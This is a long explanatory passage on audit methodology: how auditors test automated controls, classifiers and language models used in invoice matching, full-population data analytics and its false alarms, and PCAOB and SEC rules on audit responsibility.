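The auditor also looks up the tolerance in the program's settings, because a program with a 4% tolerance would pass all five tests too.

If the results are right, the auditor can conclude that the program handled the year's 10,000 invoices correctly without looking at them. The conclusion covers only what the program does by itself. If clerks can release a blocked invoice with a manager's approval, that is a manual control, and the auditor has to sample the releases. The program also cannot detect a fake order, so an employee who can both create orders and enter invoices could make a fictitious invoice match.

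An automated control may not treat every invoice the same way, though auditors can easily assume it does. A programmer may have added an exception for invoices in foreign currencies, and none of the five test invoices would reveal it. The auditor has to learn about such exceptions from the program's documentation, its code or the people who maintain it.

### IT general controls

To support the stability premise, auditors test *IT general controls*, which protect a company's computer systems as a whole. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard on auditing a company's internal controls, auditors can expect an automated control to carry less risk than a manual one only if the relevant general controls are effective. The standard names three areas of general controls, which the auditor might test at the manufacturer as follows.

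- **Program changes:** get the system's own list of changes to the matching program, and check that someone other than the programmer tested and approved each one before it went live.
- **Access:** check who can alter the program, its settings or the supplier list, and whether they need to.
- **Operations:** check that the program processed every batch of invoices and that staff followed up any failed runs.

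Settings need as much protection as code. Suppose an employee raises the tolerance from 2% to 50% in March and restores it in April. The code never changes, and an auditor who submits the five invoices in December gets the right results. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12*, since renumbered, therefore lists unauthorised changes to master data and unauthorised changes to programs as separate risks.

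Many general controls are manual, so the auditor may have to sample them. If programmers made 200 changes during the year, the auditor might examine 30 of the approvals, with the same sampling risk as for vouchers. The test of one therefore still depends indirectly on sampling. It saves work because the same general controls protect every program on the system, and the system may contain dozens of automated controls.

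This also means that one weak general control can undermine every automated control that relies on it. *GAIT for IT General Control Deficiency Assessment* (2022), a guide for internal auditors, warns that if a key control fails, the combination of controls may no longer provide reasonable assurance. The auditor can then either test more invoices directly or look for evidence that nobody exploited the weakness, for instance by comparing the current code with last year's.

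### Carrying the result into later years

If the program has not changed since last year, submitting the same five invoices again would give the same results. AS 2201 therefore allows *benchmarking*, in which the auditor tests the control once to establish a baseline and in later years, instead of repeating the test, confirms that the control has not changed. Benchmarking requires effective general controls, which the auditor must keep testing.

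One piece of evidence that a program has not changed is a report of when the company's programs were last compiled, or converted from source code into the form that runs. If the matching program was last compiled before the baseline test, its code is probably the code the auditor tested, provided the report is reliable. Benchmarking suits stable programs, and the PCAOB considers it especially effective for purchased software whose vendor does not let customers modify the source code.

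The auditor has to establish a new baseline from time to time, but the PCAOB sets no interval. When to do so depends partly on whether the business using the program has changed. AS 2201 describes a control designed for a file that contains only positive amounts. If the company starts posting credits to the account, the control stops being effective even though nobody has changed it.

### Which premises survive when the control contains a model

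The manufacturer might replace its matching program with a model trained on past invoices. The table shows how far the argument for testing the control once would still apply.

| Control | Repeatability | Uniformity | Stability | What the auditor has to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching program | Yes | Yes, for the kinds the auditor knows | Yes, if general controls work | One invoice of each kind |
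| Classifier, never retrained | Yes | No | Yes, if general controls work | A random sample of decisions |
| Classifier, retrained monthly | Until the next retraining | No | No | Each new version |
| Language model with varying answers | No | No | Only if the company locks the version and instructions | A random sample of recorded decisions |

### A classifier that stays the same

A *statistical classifier* sorts cases using patterns learned from past examples. The manufacturer's classifier compares a scanned invoice with an order, scores how likely they are to belong together, and pays the invoice if the score is above 0.9. As long as nobody changes the model, the same scan gets the same score.

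However, an auditor cannot assume that the classifier treats similar invoices uniformly. The Australian standard setter, AUASB (2021), lists the consistent application of "predefined business rules" among the benefits of IT. The classifier has no such rules from which an auditor could work out the kinds of invoice it distinguishes. Two invoices that look alike to a person may score 0.89 and 0.91.

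Emett and colleagues (2026) wrote *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* for COSO, an American committee whose framework companies commonly use to assess their controls. The guidance describes a legal team whose AI tool found termination clauses accurately in clean PDFs but much less accurately in scanned faxes. If the team had tested the tool once, on a clean PDF, it would have passed.

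The auditor therefore has to draw a random sample of the classifier's decisions, have someone work out the right answer for each, and calculate an upper limit on the error rate, as auditors do with vouchers. This approach is compatible with AS 2201, under which a control can be effective without operating perfectly. Emett and colleagues expect companies to move from a simple pass or fail towards tolerances for several kinds of error.

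An auditor can still benchmark an unchanged classifier, but the result carried forward is an error rate, which depends on the mix of invoices. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 1% of clean invoices and 20% of poor scans. If poor scans make up 5% of the total, the overall error rate is about 2%. If they rise to 30% the next year, the error rate is 6.7%, even though the program's compilation dates have not changed.

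### A model that the company retrains

Retraining the model on newer data can change any of its decisions. When a programmer edits the matching program, the auditor can usually find which lines changed and retest the kinds of invoice they affect. After a retraining, the auditor can use the general controls to confirm that someone approved the new version, but not that it makes the same decisions as the old one.

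If a control changes during the year, an auditor who wants a separate conclusion about each version needs a separate sample for each. If the manufacturer retrains its model every month, the auditor needs 12 samples of 60 invoices, or 720 in total.

A cheaper method is to run the old and new versions on the same invoices. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree, so

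new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of disagreement

If the old version's upper limit is 1% and the two versions disagree on 50 of 10,000 invoices, the new version's upper limit is 1.5%. Someone can then check those 50 invoices to see whether the new version is better or worse. Emett and colleagues include a similar step in their example of a model that monitors expense claims. People test each retrained version alongside its predecessor before it goes live.

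The company also has to record the versions it rejected. If it trains ten versions that each fail 5% of the time, and tests each on a fresh sample of 60 invoices, the chance that at least one passes is 38%. An auditor who sees only the successful test would overrate the model.

### A language model whose answers vary

Language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, usually generate text by picking each word at random, with more likely words picked more often. A model asked twice about the same invoice may approve it the first time and block it the second. Emett and colleagues call such systems "probabilistic, not deterministic" and advise companies to treat their outputs as claims that need checking.

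If a model wrongly approves a particular invoice one time in ten, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the problem. The auditor would have to submit the invoice 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing the error, and would still know nothing about other invoices.

Random variation does not make the overall error rate harder to bound. The auditor can draw 60 invoices at random, check the model's decision on each, and use the usual formula, because it does not matter whether an error came from a difficult invoice or from random variation in the model's output. Running a few invoices many times is much less informative. Suppose 10% of invoices are difficult and the model gets those wrong half the time, for an overall error rate of 5%. The chance of seeing no errors is 4.6% if the auditor runs sixty invoices once each, but 53% if the auditor runs six invoices ten times each.

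Variation in a model's decisions weakens *re-performance*, in which the auditor carries out the control again to see whether the result is the same. AS 2201 ranks this as ordinarily the strongest kind of test. But a model that blocks an invoice in the auditor's December test may have approved the same invoice in March, so the auditor needs a record of the original decision.

Inconsistency in a model's decisions also helps a dishonest supplier. The matching program would block the same bad invoice every time, but a model that approves it one time in ten has a 65% chance of approving it at least once in ten submissions, unless another control catches the repeats. A supplier may also write the invoice to mislead the model, and an error rate measured on ordinary invoices does not show how often that would succeed.

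### Locking the version and logging the decisions

A company can restore part of the argument for testing once by managing the model like any other program. Emett and colleagues recommend placing models and their settings under the same access and change controls as other IT assets. For important uses, they also recommend logging the model's instructions, outputs and version in enough detail to support an audit. In one of their examples, an AI tool posts accounting entries automatically if its confidence is above a threshold. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people and a new sample of the results.

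Locking the version restores stability, and a reliable log can show that the lock held. If all 10,000 entries carry the same version number, the auditor has evidence comparable to a compilation date. The log also gives the auditor a complete list to sample from and records what the model was shown. It provides more evidence than a signature on a voucher, and it suits *ISA 330*, which requires evidence of how a control operated during the period, how consistently, and by what means.

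The company can also recover some repeatability by setting the model to always choose the most likely word, although differences in how servers run the calculation can still change an answer. It cannot recover uniformity, however, because a locked model that misreads one supplier's invoices will keep misreading them, and a test on another supplier's invoice will not reveal the error. An auditor can treat a locked and logged language model much like the unchanged classifier, testing a proper sample once and carrying the error rate forward while the invoices stay similar. This reduces repeat testing, but the baseline test needs at least 60 items rather than one.

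The PCAOB favours benchmarking for purchased software because customers cannot alter it, but when a vendor hosts the model, the vendor can still change it and the company cannot lock it. In the legal team's case, a vendor's update made the tool worse at reading scanned text. The team reversed the update within 24 hours of finding the problem, but it relied on quarterly monitoring, which could have missed the fault for months. For outsourced services in general, AS 2201 lets the company's auditor use a report by the provider's own auditor if that report includes tests of whether the controls worked. The company's auditor must also ask about later changes.

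### Guidance from regulators and professional bodies

American regulators have so far avoided detailed rules on testing controls that contain AI. CalCPA, California's accountants' society, notes that the PCAOB's recent amendments on technology require auditors to test relevant IT general controls but do not address AI specifically. In November 2025, PCAOB member Christina Ho said that the board had fallen behind and that firms needed guidance on validating models, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025).

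The SEC's accounting staff have described the problem more specifically than the remedy. KPMG's *AI's transformative role in financial reporting* (2025) reports that Anita Doutt, an SEC accountant, told a conference that AI models need continuous monitoring rather than periodic checks. The test of one and benchmarking are both periodic checks, so her view counts against using either on a changing model.

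In June 2026 Michal Dusza, the SEC's deputy chief accountant, said that AI was moving too fast for prescriptive guidance (Ho, 2026, *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*). Dusza also said that traditionally only a small group could change a financial system, but companies now encourage employees at all levels to build AI tools. This makes controls over access and program changes harder to operate.

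Dusza had said that the staff might issue reminders, and on December 3 the chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, published a statement subtitled "The Guiding Principles Still Hold", according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The Chinese outlet 观点新媒体 summarises the statement in *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026) as saying that management remains responsible for the accounts and controls and cannot pass this responsibility to technology vendors.

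Emett and colleagues list five ways to check a model: human review, tests on cases with known answers, comparison with a second model, monitoring of outputs for anomalies, and validation by an outside party. Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of finance executives, recommends the first four in its own 2026 framework. It advises companies to validate outcomes instead of trying to audit the inside of a "black box". This is sensible if it means comparing the model's decisions with the right answers. But AS 2201 does not let an auditor infer that a control works merely because the accounts contained no errors.

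With human review, management may not need to rely on the model. Emett and colleagues say that management relies on AI if it approves a match from the AI's output alone, but not if an employee repeats the matching on all or a sample of the items. The auditor can then test the employee's work like any other manual control. As with vouchers, a signature alone would not show that the employee repeated the matching.

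Checking a model against a second one has the same weakness as the audit risk formula. If two models are each wrong on 5% of invoices and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.25%. If the second model repeats half of the first one's mistakes, perhaps because they learned from similar data, both are wrong on 2.5%, and the comparison detects none of these errors.

KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) stresses that the COSO guidance is not a required framework and that testing methods are still evolving. It adds that when a company changes an AI tool to fix a problem, it should consider whether the problem was also a control deficiency. A company that improves its model in November may therefore have to explain to the auditor how well the control worked from January to October.

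Auditors also have to find out which controls contain AI. In a practice aid published in October 2026, the AICPA tells them to establish early in the audit how much a client relies on AI (Bacudo 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). The aid distinguishes AI from standard automation because the difference may affect the auditor's risk assessment. CAQ (2026) warns of "invisible AI" inside ordinary accounting systems, and KPMG (2026) reports that external auditors now ask clients whether their financial reporting involves AI. An auditor who does not ask could test a matching program on a single item without knowing that the vendor has added a learned model to it.

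## Testing every transaction

The matching program in the last section belongs to the company, and the auditor tests it as one of the company's controls. Auditors can also run their own software on a copy of all the company's records, which is *full-population testing*. Auditors usually call this kind of work data analytics. The PCAOB calls it *technology-assisted analysis*, a term that also covers software used on only part of the records.

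Testing every transaction removes sampling risk. If the manufacturer's managers approve payments electronically, software can check all 10,000 as easily as 60. An auditor who finds 12 missing approvals knows the deviation rate in those records is 0.12%, and needs no upper limit or confidence level. The software will also find the small branch whose manager never approves anything, which a sample of 60 had a 30% chance of missing.

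According to the PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024), auditors use these tools mainly to decide where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. Some also increasingly use them to test the transactions themselves, most often in revenue, customer debts, inventory, journal entries, expected credit losses and investments.

### Matching, recalculating and scoring

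To match purchases, the auditor loads the year's orders, warehouse receipts and invoices, links them by order number, and has the software compare suppliers, quantities and prices. If the company ordered 100 pumps at $500 each, the warehouse recorded 90 and the supplier billed for 100, the software lists a difference of $5,000. If all three records show 100, the auditor still has not confirmed that the pumps exist.

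In a recalculation, the auditor repeats the company's arithmetic for every item, using the same inputs. Suppose a company writes off a $1 million machine over ten years, at $100,000 a year. Software can recalculate the charge for this and every other asset in a few seconds. If the machine will last only five years, the charge should be $200,000 a year, but the recalculation will still match the books because it uses the same ten-year life.

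Scoring works on *journal entries*, the records that add amounts to some accounts and take them from others. A manager can inflate profit with one false entry, so auditors look for unusual ones. The simplest tools apply rules, such as flagging entries posted on a Sunday or those that fall just below an approval limit. Others learn from the data what is normal. *Outlier Detection in Auditing* uses unsupervised learning, which needs no examples of known errors, to pick transactions from companies' general ledgers for an auditor to examine by hand. A high score means only that an entry is unusual. The sale of a factory is unusual but may be genuine, and a false entry repeated every week may look normal because there are so many like it.

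| Test | What goes in | What comes out | What it can prove | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Orders, receipts and invoices | Records that disagree or have no counterpart | The records agree with each other | A fake purchase with a full set of fake records |
| Recalculation | The inputs to each figure, and the formula | Figures that differ from the company's | The arithmetic is right | A wrong input, such as too long a life for a machine |
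| Scoring | Every journal entry, with its date, amount, accounts and author | A ranked list of entries | An entry is unusual | A false entry that resembles many others |

Under American rules, an auditor who identifies a significant risk, such as a risk of fraud, must perform a test of details and cannot rely on analytical procedures alone. Matching each invoice to an order and a payment can qualify as a test of details. A score only selects entries, so the auditor still has to check the evidence behind them.

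### Records that agree but are false

Testing every transaction does not by itself reduce non-sampling risk. The PCAOB warns in paragraph .11 of AS 2315 that an auditor who tests every item can still miss a material misstatement.

Suppose an employee of the manufacturer has invented 80 customers who each owe $5,000, or $400,000 in all, and has created an order, a shipping record and an invoice for each. Software that matches these records for all 5,000 customers will find nothing wrong. An auditor who draws 100 dollars at random from the $12.5 million ledger, and asks the customers who owe them to confirm their debts, has about a 96% chance of picking at least one of the fakes. That customer will not confirm unless the employee has also arranged to answer the auditor's letters. In this case, checking a small sample against outside evidence is far more likely to detect the fraud than testing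 all of the company's own records.

Testing every transaction can reveal some missing records, but not all. By matching every shipping record to an invoice, an auditor can find all the recorded shipments that nobody billed, whereas a sample could miss some. Neither method will find unbilled goods that left without a shipping record.

In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor matches the quantities a company invoiced to the quantities it shipped, using information the company produced. The auditor may also need to examine a sample of information from outside the company, such as customers' purchase orders and cash receipts. An auditor who has tested every transaction may therefore still need to sample, because the better evidence is available only one item at a time.

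Auditors can seldom get outside evidence for every transaction. CFO Brew's *How AI is reshaping the audit* reports that Will Bible, who leads digital audit products at Deloitte, told the PCAOB's investor advisers in April 2026 that there are "not many places" to find full populations of good, reliable external evidence. In 2023 all the analysis tools at six large American firms used the client's own data, and only about 20% also used third-party data. The PCAOB's investor advisers had already warned that auditors might rely too heavily on company-produced information, and PCAOB inspectors had found audits in which the auditor did not properly evaluate whether such information was relevant and reliable.

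Even outside evidence often reaches the auditor through the company, for example as a file of bank receipts. Under a new paragraph of the PCAOB's evidence standard, AS 1105, the auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company handled it. The auditor then tests either whether the company changed it or the controls over how the company receives and processes it. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) relaxes the testing requirement. Inspectors will not object if an auditor skips the separate testing after concluding that there is at most a "remote possibility" of a change that would make the information unreliable. The board's staff published examples two weeks later (PCAOB, 2025).

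The exemption avoids pointless work when the information plays a small part in the audit. But to use it, the auditor has to judge that tampering is unlikely without first doing the test that would reveal it, and someone who had altered the file carefully would want the auditor to reach that conclusion.

### Twenty thousand flags

Full-population tests also produce false alarms. Suppose a retailer receives 2 million invoices a year, of which 400 are wrong. If the auditor's software flags 90% of the wrong invoices and 1% of the correct ones, it will flag 360 wrong invoices and about 20,000 correct ones.

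| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong invoices | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Correct invoices | 19,996 | 1,979,604 | 1,999,600 |
| Total | 20,356 | 1,979,644 | 2,000,000 |

The software flags about 20,400 invoices, and only 360 of them, or one in 57, are wrong. If an auditor needs ten minutes to check each flag, the whole list will take about 3,400 hours, nearly two years' work for one person.

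The flags are still much more useful than a random sample of the same size, which would contain about four wrong invoices. But correct invoices outnumber wrong ones by 5,000 to one, so even a 1% error rate on the correct invoices produces about 50 false flags for every wrong invoice.

For the same reason, the accuracy of the flags depends on the company's error rate as well as on the software. If 4% of the retailer's invoices were wrong, the same software would flag about 91,000 invoices, and 79% of those would contain real errors. A vendor could demonstrate the tool on a ledger full of errors and truthfully report that most of its flags were right, even though an auditor using it on well-kept books would find that almost all of them were false alarms.

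The auditor can usually make the software stricter about what it flags, but it will then miss more of the transactions it should catch. The figures in the next table are invented, but any tool that works by scoring has this trade-off.

| Setting | Wrong invoices flagged | Correct invoices flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are real | Wrong invoices missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very loose | 95% | 5% | 100,360 | 0.4% | 20 |
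| Loose | 90% | 1% | 20,356 | 1.8% | 40 |
| Strict | 70% | 0.1% | 2,280 | 12% | 120 |
| Very strict | 50% | 0.01% | 400 | 50% | 200 |

An auditor with a deadline will be tempted to choose a setting that produces only as many flags as the team has time to check. Two commenters on the PCAOB's proposal asked how the rules apply when an auditor modifies an analysis after completing it. The new paragraphs on tests of details contain no specific rule for this.

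In practice the auditor would not know the 90% figure. The auditor can check the flags to see how many are false, but the missed errors are scattered among nearly 2 million unflagged invoices. The auditor would have to examine about 150,000 of those at random for a 95% chance of finding even one missed error. An easier method is to plant known errors in a copy of the data and see how many the software catches. If it catches 60 out of 60, it probably misses less than 5% of errors like the ones planted, by the same calculation as for the clean vouchers. The test does not measure how well the software catches kinds of error that the auditor did not think of planting.

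### Working through the flags

The auditor can sometimes test flagged items as a group. In an example from the PCAOB, a test of revenue flags many payments that differ from the invoiced amounts. The auditor finds that exchange rates caused the differences, that the customers' contracts allow for them, and that the company accounted for them properly. The auditor may then be able to group these items. Grouping may not be appropriate if the flagged items have nothing in common.

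The auditor can also start with the largest amounts. Suppose the retailer's flagged invoices total $10 million, the 2,000 largest make up $8 million, and the tolerable misstatement is $5 million. After examining those 2,000, the auditor knows that the other 18,356 cannot be overstated by more than $2 million, even if every one is fictitious. This limit requires no assumption about probability. The method does not cover invoices recorded at too low an amount, and it may miss a small flagged invoice that points to fraud by a senior manager.

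Researchers have concentrated on ranking flags by how suspicious they are. *Multidimensional audit data selection (MADS)* (No, Lee and colleagues, 2019) starts from the problem that software often produces more outliers than auditors can investigate. In its framework, experts use their professional knowledge and what they know about the client to create risk filters. The framework then ranks the remaining outliers by priority, so that the auditor tests the most suspicious ones in detail.

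A second filter shows why combining evidence helps. Suppose it flags 80% of the retailer's wrong invoices and 5% of the correct ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first filter's. The auditor applies it to the 20,356 invoices already flagged.

| Priority | Flags | Wrong invoices among them | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: both filters flag the invoice | 1,288 | 288 | 22% |
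| Low: only the first filter does | 19,068 | 72 | 0.4% |

The auditor finds 80% of the wrong invoices on the list by examining the high-priority group, which is 6% of the flags. Real filters are likely to do worse because their mistakes overlap. An invoice from a new foreign supplier might be unusual in its currency, amount and timing, and so trigger several filters even though it is correct.

The auditor can then sample the low-priority group. A random sample of 300 with no errors would put an upper limit of about 1% on the error rate, or 190 wrong invoices out of 19,068. With one error in the sample, the limit would rise to about 300 invoices. The opinion depends on the money involved, so the auditor would do better to draw the sample by monetary unit. Both methods introduce sampling risk again, but in a smaller population, and after the auditor has examined the items most likely to be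 wrong.

Internal auditors have the same problem throughout the year if they use *continuous auditing*, in which software checks transactions as they occur and reports exceptions for people to follow up. *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing* (2025) traces the idea to articles from 1989 and 1991. It describes the usual solution as estimating the likelihood that each transaction is incorrect and investigating the most suspicious ones by hand. The ranking depends on the accuracy of those estimates, and a new kind of fraud could rank near the bottom.

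### What the PCAOB requires

The PCAOB adopted its amendments on technology-assisted analysis in June 2024, and the SEC approved them that August in its *Order Granting Approval of Amendments* (2024). According to the PCAOB's page on the amendments, they apply to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. For calendar-year companies, the first audits under the new rules are therefore those of the 2026 accounts.

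The amended standards don't require auditors to use any software. An investor group wanted the board to consider requiring certain tools, but the board replied that this was outside the project's scope. The main changes concern what auditors do with the software's results.

- An auditor who identifies items for investigation in a test of details has to determine whether they indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls, individually or together.
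- An auditor who tests only selected items, such as those the software flagged, has to consider whether the remaining items could contain a material misstatement. If there is a reasonable possibility that they do, the auditor must test them too.
- An auditor who uses one procedure for several purposes has to achieve each purpose. For example, an analysis of purchases might show that the company paid many new suppliers, which helps the auditor assess risk, and also match every payment to an approved order, which tests the payments.
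- The data must be detailed enough for its purpose. To value home loans by the price of the houses behind them, an auditor should prefer local house sales to figures that also include commercial property.

The second rule matters most for full-population testing. Even if the retailer's auditor clears all 20,356 flags, the 40 wrong invoices the software missed are still in the accounts. The auditor needs some reason to believe the unflagged invoices are not materially wrong, and the absence of a flag is a good reason only if the auditor knows what the software can detect.

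Commenters asked the board whether auditors may sample the flagged items or must examine all of them. The board prescribed neither, but it requires the auditor's approach to produce enough evidence for the purpose of the test. Commenters also asked whether an analysis that covers every item and flags none is sufficient by itself. The board answered that circumstances vary too much for it to say. This leaves auditors to guess what an inspector will accept, but it is reasonable, because a clean match against bank records is much stronger evidence than a clean match between two files that the same clerk maintains.

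That uncertainty has discouraged auditors from using data analytics. In *An Exploratory Study into the Use of Audit Data Analytics* (Eilifsen, Kinserdal and colleagues, 2020), the heads of professional practice at five international firms in Norway reported significant uncertainty about how inspectors would respond. In an American survey by Austin and colleagues, which the PCAOB cites, auditors said they performed tests both with and without data analytics. Doing both gives an auditor more evidence but saves no time.

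The FRC had found the same caution in Britain. According to the PCAOB's summary, auditors of 2015 accounts used data analytics less commonly than the market might have expected. The six large American firms had an average of about 13 tools each in 2018 and about 18 in 2023, although firms generally do not require audit teams to use them. Seven smaller firms averaged about six in 2023. These counts are rough because one firm may list as a single tool what another lists as three.

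Opinions within the PCAOB differ on whether the greater danger is discouraging new audit technology or relying on it too much. The PCAOB speech *Leading With Clarity* (2025), from late that year, argued that the board could not afford to be the regulator that "inadvertently discourages beneficial technological advancement in auditing". In December 2025, acting chair George Botic accepted that AI lets auditors analyse entire populations in some cases, but warned that relying on it too much could threaten their scepticism and judgement, according to CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB* (2025).

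The November 2026 version of the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* includes plans for staff guidance on auditors' own use of AI and on how a company's use of AI in financial reporting affects its audit. The board is also considering changes to its fraud standard to take account of new technology, but the staff are still drawing up a project plan. A June 2024 proposal on the analytical procedures that auditors use as evidence no longer appears among the current projects.

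### How others judge an auditor who tested everything

An auditor who tests every transaction and misses a fraud cannot explain, as an auditor who sampled could, that the sample happened not to include it. Jurors might blame this auditor more than one who sampled, because the fraudulent transaction was in the data the software examined. Or they might blame the auditor less, because testing everything seems more diligent than testing 60 items.

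The flags could make the auditor's position worse. In the retailer's case, the software has a 90% chance of flagging any given wrong invoice. American auditors have to document their procedures and results well enough for an experienced outside auditor to understand them, so the working papers may well show that the software flagged the invoice and nobody followed it up. A lawyer can later present that flag as a clear warning, even though it was one of 20,356 at the time. An auditor can prepare for this by recording why the team examined some flags first and what it did about the rest.

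Researchers have studied these reactions in experiments. Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Sanderson (2022) examined how data analytics and the auditor's opinion on the company's internal controls affect perceptions of audit quality, assurance and negligence. Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2023) studied auditors themselves, examining false alarms and consistent rewards for scepticism as opposing influences on whether they act sceptically. The second question matters for the retailer's audit because a team member will often check dozens of correct invoices in a row before reaching a wrong one.

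The PCAOB, which cites both papers, considers such experiments potentially useful to auditors but warns that the results may not apply in other settings, because they come from hypothetical choices rather than real audits. This caution applies especially to trials, where jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate together, and where the defence's expert would presumably explain the false-alarm arithmetic.

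### What the firms' AI tools do

AI has extended full-population testing from tables of data to documents. In 2023, less than 7% of the large American firms' tools used AI, blockchain or robotic process automation. By April 2026, according to CFO Brew, Shawn Panson of PwC was describing tools that had gone in six months from only reading PDFs to processing 30 types of data and matching information between two sets of records. Software that can read a contract or a delivery note lets an auditor compare the ledger with far more of the evidence behind it, but it also adds a new source of false alarms. If the software misreads one invoice in 200, a test of the manufacturer's 10,000 invoices will flag about 50 differences that don't exist.

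Melissa Burgum, corporate controller of the consulting company Accenture, said that its auditors examine all its revenue transactions and use algorithms to find outliers. This produces "slightly more findings", but the auditors' samples are getting smaller and Burgum thinks the audit is better. She also spends almost a full day each year with the auditors going through how they use AI.

Under the audit risk model, smaller samples make sense if the analysis of the whole population catches errors that the sample would otherwise have had to catch. They make less sense if the analysis relies on the company's records and the sample was the auditor's main source of outside evidence. With the 80 invented customers, an auditor who cut the number of confirmations from 100 to 20 because the records matched perfectly would lower the chance of picking at least one fake from 96% to 48%.

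Bible described AI at Deloitte as an "accelerator" for gathering data and doing research, with auditors reviewing its output. Bible did not think AI tools could evaluate anomalies yet, but said this might change and the models were getting markedly better every couple of months. PwC builds its own AI agents and controls the data that goes into them. It pilots each tool before release and then measures the tool's performance daily. PwC has cut entry-level hiring by a couple of percentage points.

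If AI agents take over the first review of anomalies, people will spend far less time on false alarms. Suppose an agent checks all 20,356 of the retailer's flags and correctly dismisses 95% of the false ones, but also dismisses 5% of the real ones. That leaves people with 1,342 flags to check, about a quarter of them real. The agent also dismisses 18 wrong invoices, which brings the total missed to 58. A person should therefore recheck a random sample of the dismissed flags, as with any other set of automated decisions. The agent's mistakes may also follow a pattern. If it accepts plausible written explanations too readily, a dishonest manager can supply one for every flag.

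Jim Logothetis, who became chair of the PCAOB in February 2026, expects people to keep part of the work. In CFO Brew's *The PCAOB should not be “a black box,” chair says* (2026), Logothetis calls auditing "part science and part art" and says the science may become automated, "but the art is always going to come down to people". *PCAOB's Logothetis* (Hood, 2026) reports that in September Logothetis still held that AI can do only part of an auditor's job, though it would make accounting stronger.

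This view is hard to test, because the line between science and art can move whenever software takes over another task. Auditors once had to match documents themselves, and Bible's remarks suggest that software could also take over evaluating anomalies. The case for human judgement is stronger where the evidence lies outside the data. An auditor who visits the warehouse may notice that the pumps are rusty, or that the manager who explains every flag seems unusually nervous.

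Smaller firms may not be able to keep up. Logothetis said in April that it is almost impossible for them to develop some of these tools with the money they have, and that this is a major reason they turn to private equity. The regulator is also behind. PwC has demonstrated its AI tools to PCAOB inspectors, who Logothetis thinks need to understand a firm's platform at least as well as its auditors do. But the board had "just started thinking about" training them on AI, and Logothetis admitted that "the firms are ahead of us".

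## Who signs, who inspects, and how often opinions fail

Investors see only a short, signed report, not the auditor's samples, projections or lists of flagged invoices. The signature identifies who has to answer for the work, and regulators can later inspect the working papers to check whether the evidence supports the opinion.

### The engagement partner

Each audit has an *engagement partner*, the member of the firm who is in charge of it. The manufacturer's partner may never look at a voucher, because junior staff examine the 60 in the sample. In paragraph .10 of AS 1000, the PCAOB nevertheless makes the partner responsible for

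- assigning and supervising the audit team
- determining that the team planned and performed the audit properly, so as to obtain reasonable assurance
- evaluating whether the team dealt appropriately with significant findings
- determining that the main judgements and conclusions are appropriate and rest on sufficient appropriate evidence
- determining that the auditor made every communication the rules require.

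The partner must be able to explain why 60 vouchers were enough and why the team accepted management's account of an unusual one, but does not have to recheck the vouchers.

Countries differ on whether the partner signs personally.

| | Who signs the audit report | Where the public finds the partner's name |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The firm | In a PCAOB database, and in the report if the firm chooses |
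| United Kingdom | The partner, in their own name, for the firm | In the report |
| European Union | The individual auditor, for the firm | In the report, unless publication would put the auditor in danger |

The EU's rule comes from its 2006 audit directive. Britain's comes from the Companies Act 2006 and applies to financial years beginning on or after April 6, 2008.

In 2009 the PCAOB considered requiring the audit partner to sign the report personally, but in 2015 it settled for disclosure of the partner's name. For each report on a listed company, the audit firm files Form AP, which names the partner and any other accounting firms that took part. Anyone can search the filings online. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the naming rule took effect for reports issued on or after January 31, 2017. In one sweep, the PCAOB found four firms that had filed their forms only after it reprimanded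 them, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Fines Four Accounting Firms for Failing to File Form APs*.

### The executives' certificates

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, requires a listed company's chief executive and finance chief to sign their own certification of each annual and quarterly report. Under section 302, they state that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially untrue statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's position. They also take responsibility for the company's controls and state that they have told the auditor about any serious weaknesses and any fraud involving management.

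Section 906 adds a criminal penalty. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the false certification was wilful.

Unlike the audit opinion, these certificates depend on what the executives know. A finance chief who has never heard of the manufacturer's 80 invented customers can truthfully sign, and a chief executive who invented them will sign too, so the auditor can't treat the certificate as independent evidence about the debts. The certificate is more useful after a misstatement is found, because executives who signed it can't easily claim that the accounts were somebody else's job. It also covers quarterly reports, which auditors review but don't audit.

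### When an auditor is liable

An auditor can be wrong without having broken any rule, and can break the rules without being wrong.

| | Accounts fairly presented | Accounts materially misstated |
|---|---|---|
| **Proper audit** | Correct opinion, no breach | Wrong opinion, no breach |
| **Deficient audit** | Correct opinion, but a breach | Wrong opinion and a breach |

Suppose the manufacturer's auditor writes to 100 customers, gets convincing replies, and has no reason to suspect that an accomplice wrote some of them. The opinion may be wrong, but the auditor did what the standards require. Another auditor who skips the letters has broken the standards, even if every debt turns out to be real and the opinion is correct. Under paragraph .18 of AS 1000, an auditor should give a clean opinion only after following the standards and gathering sufficient appropriate evidence.

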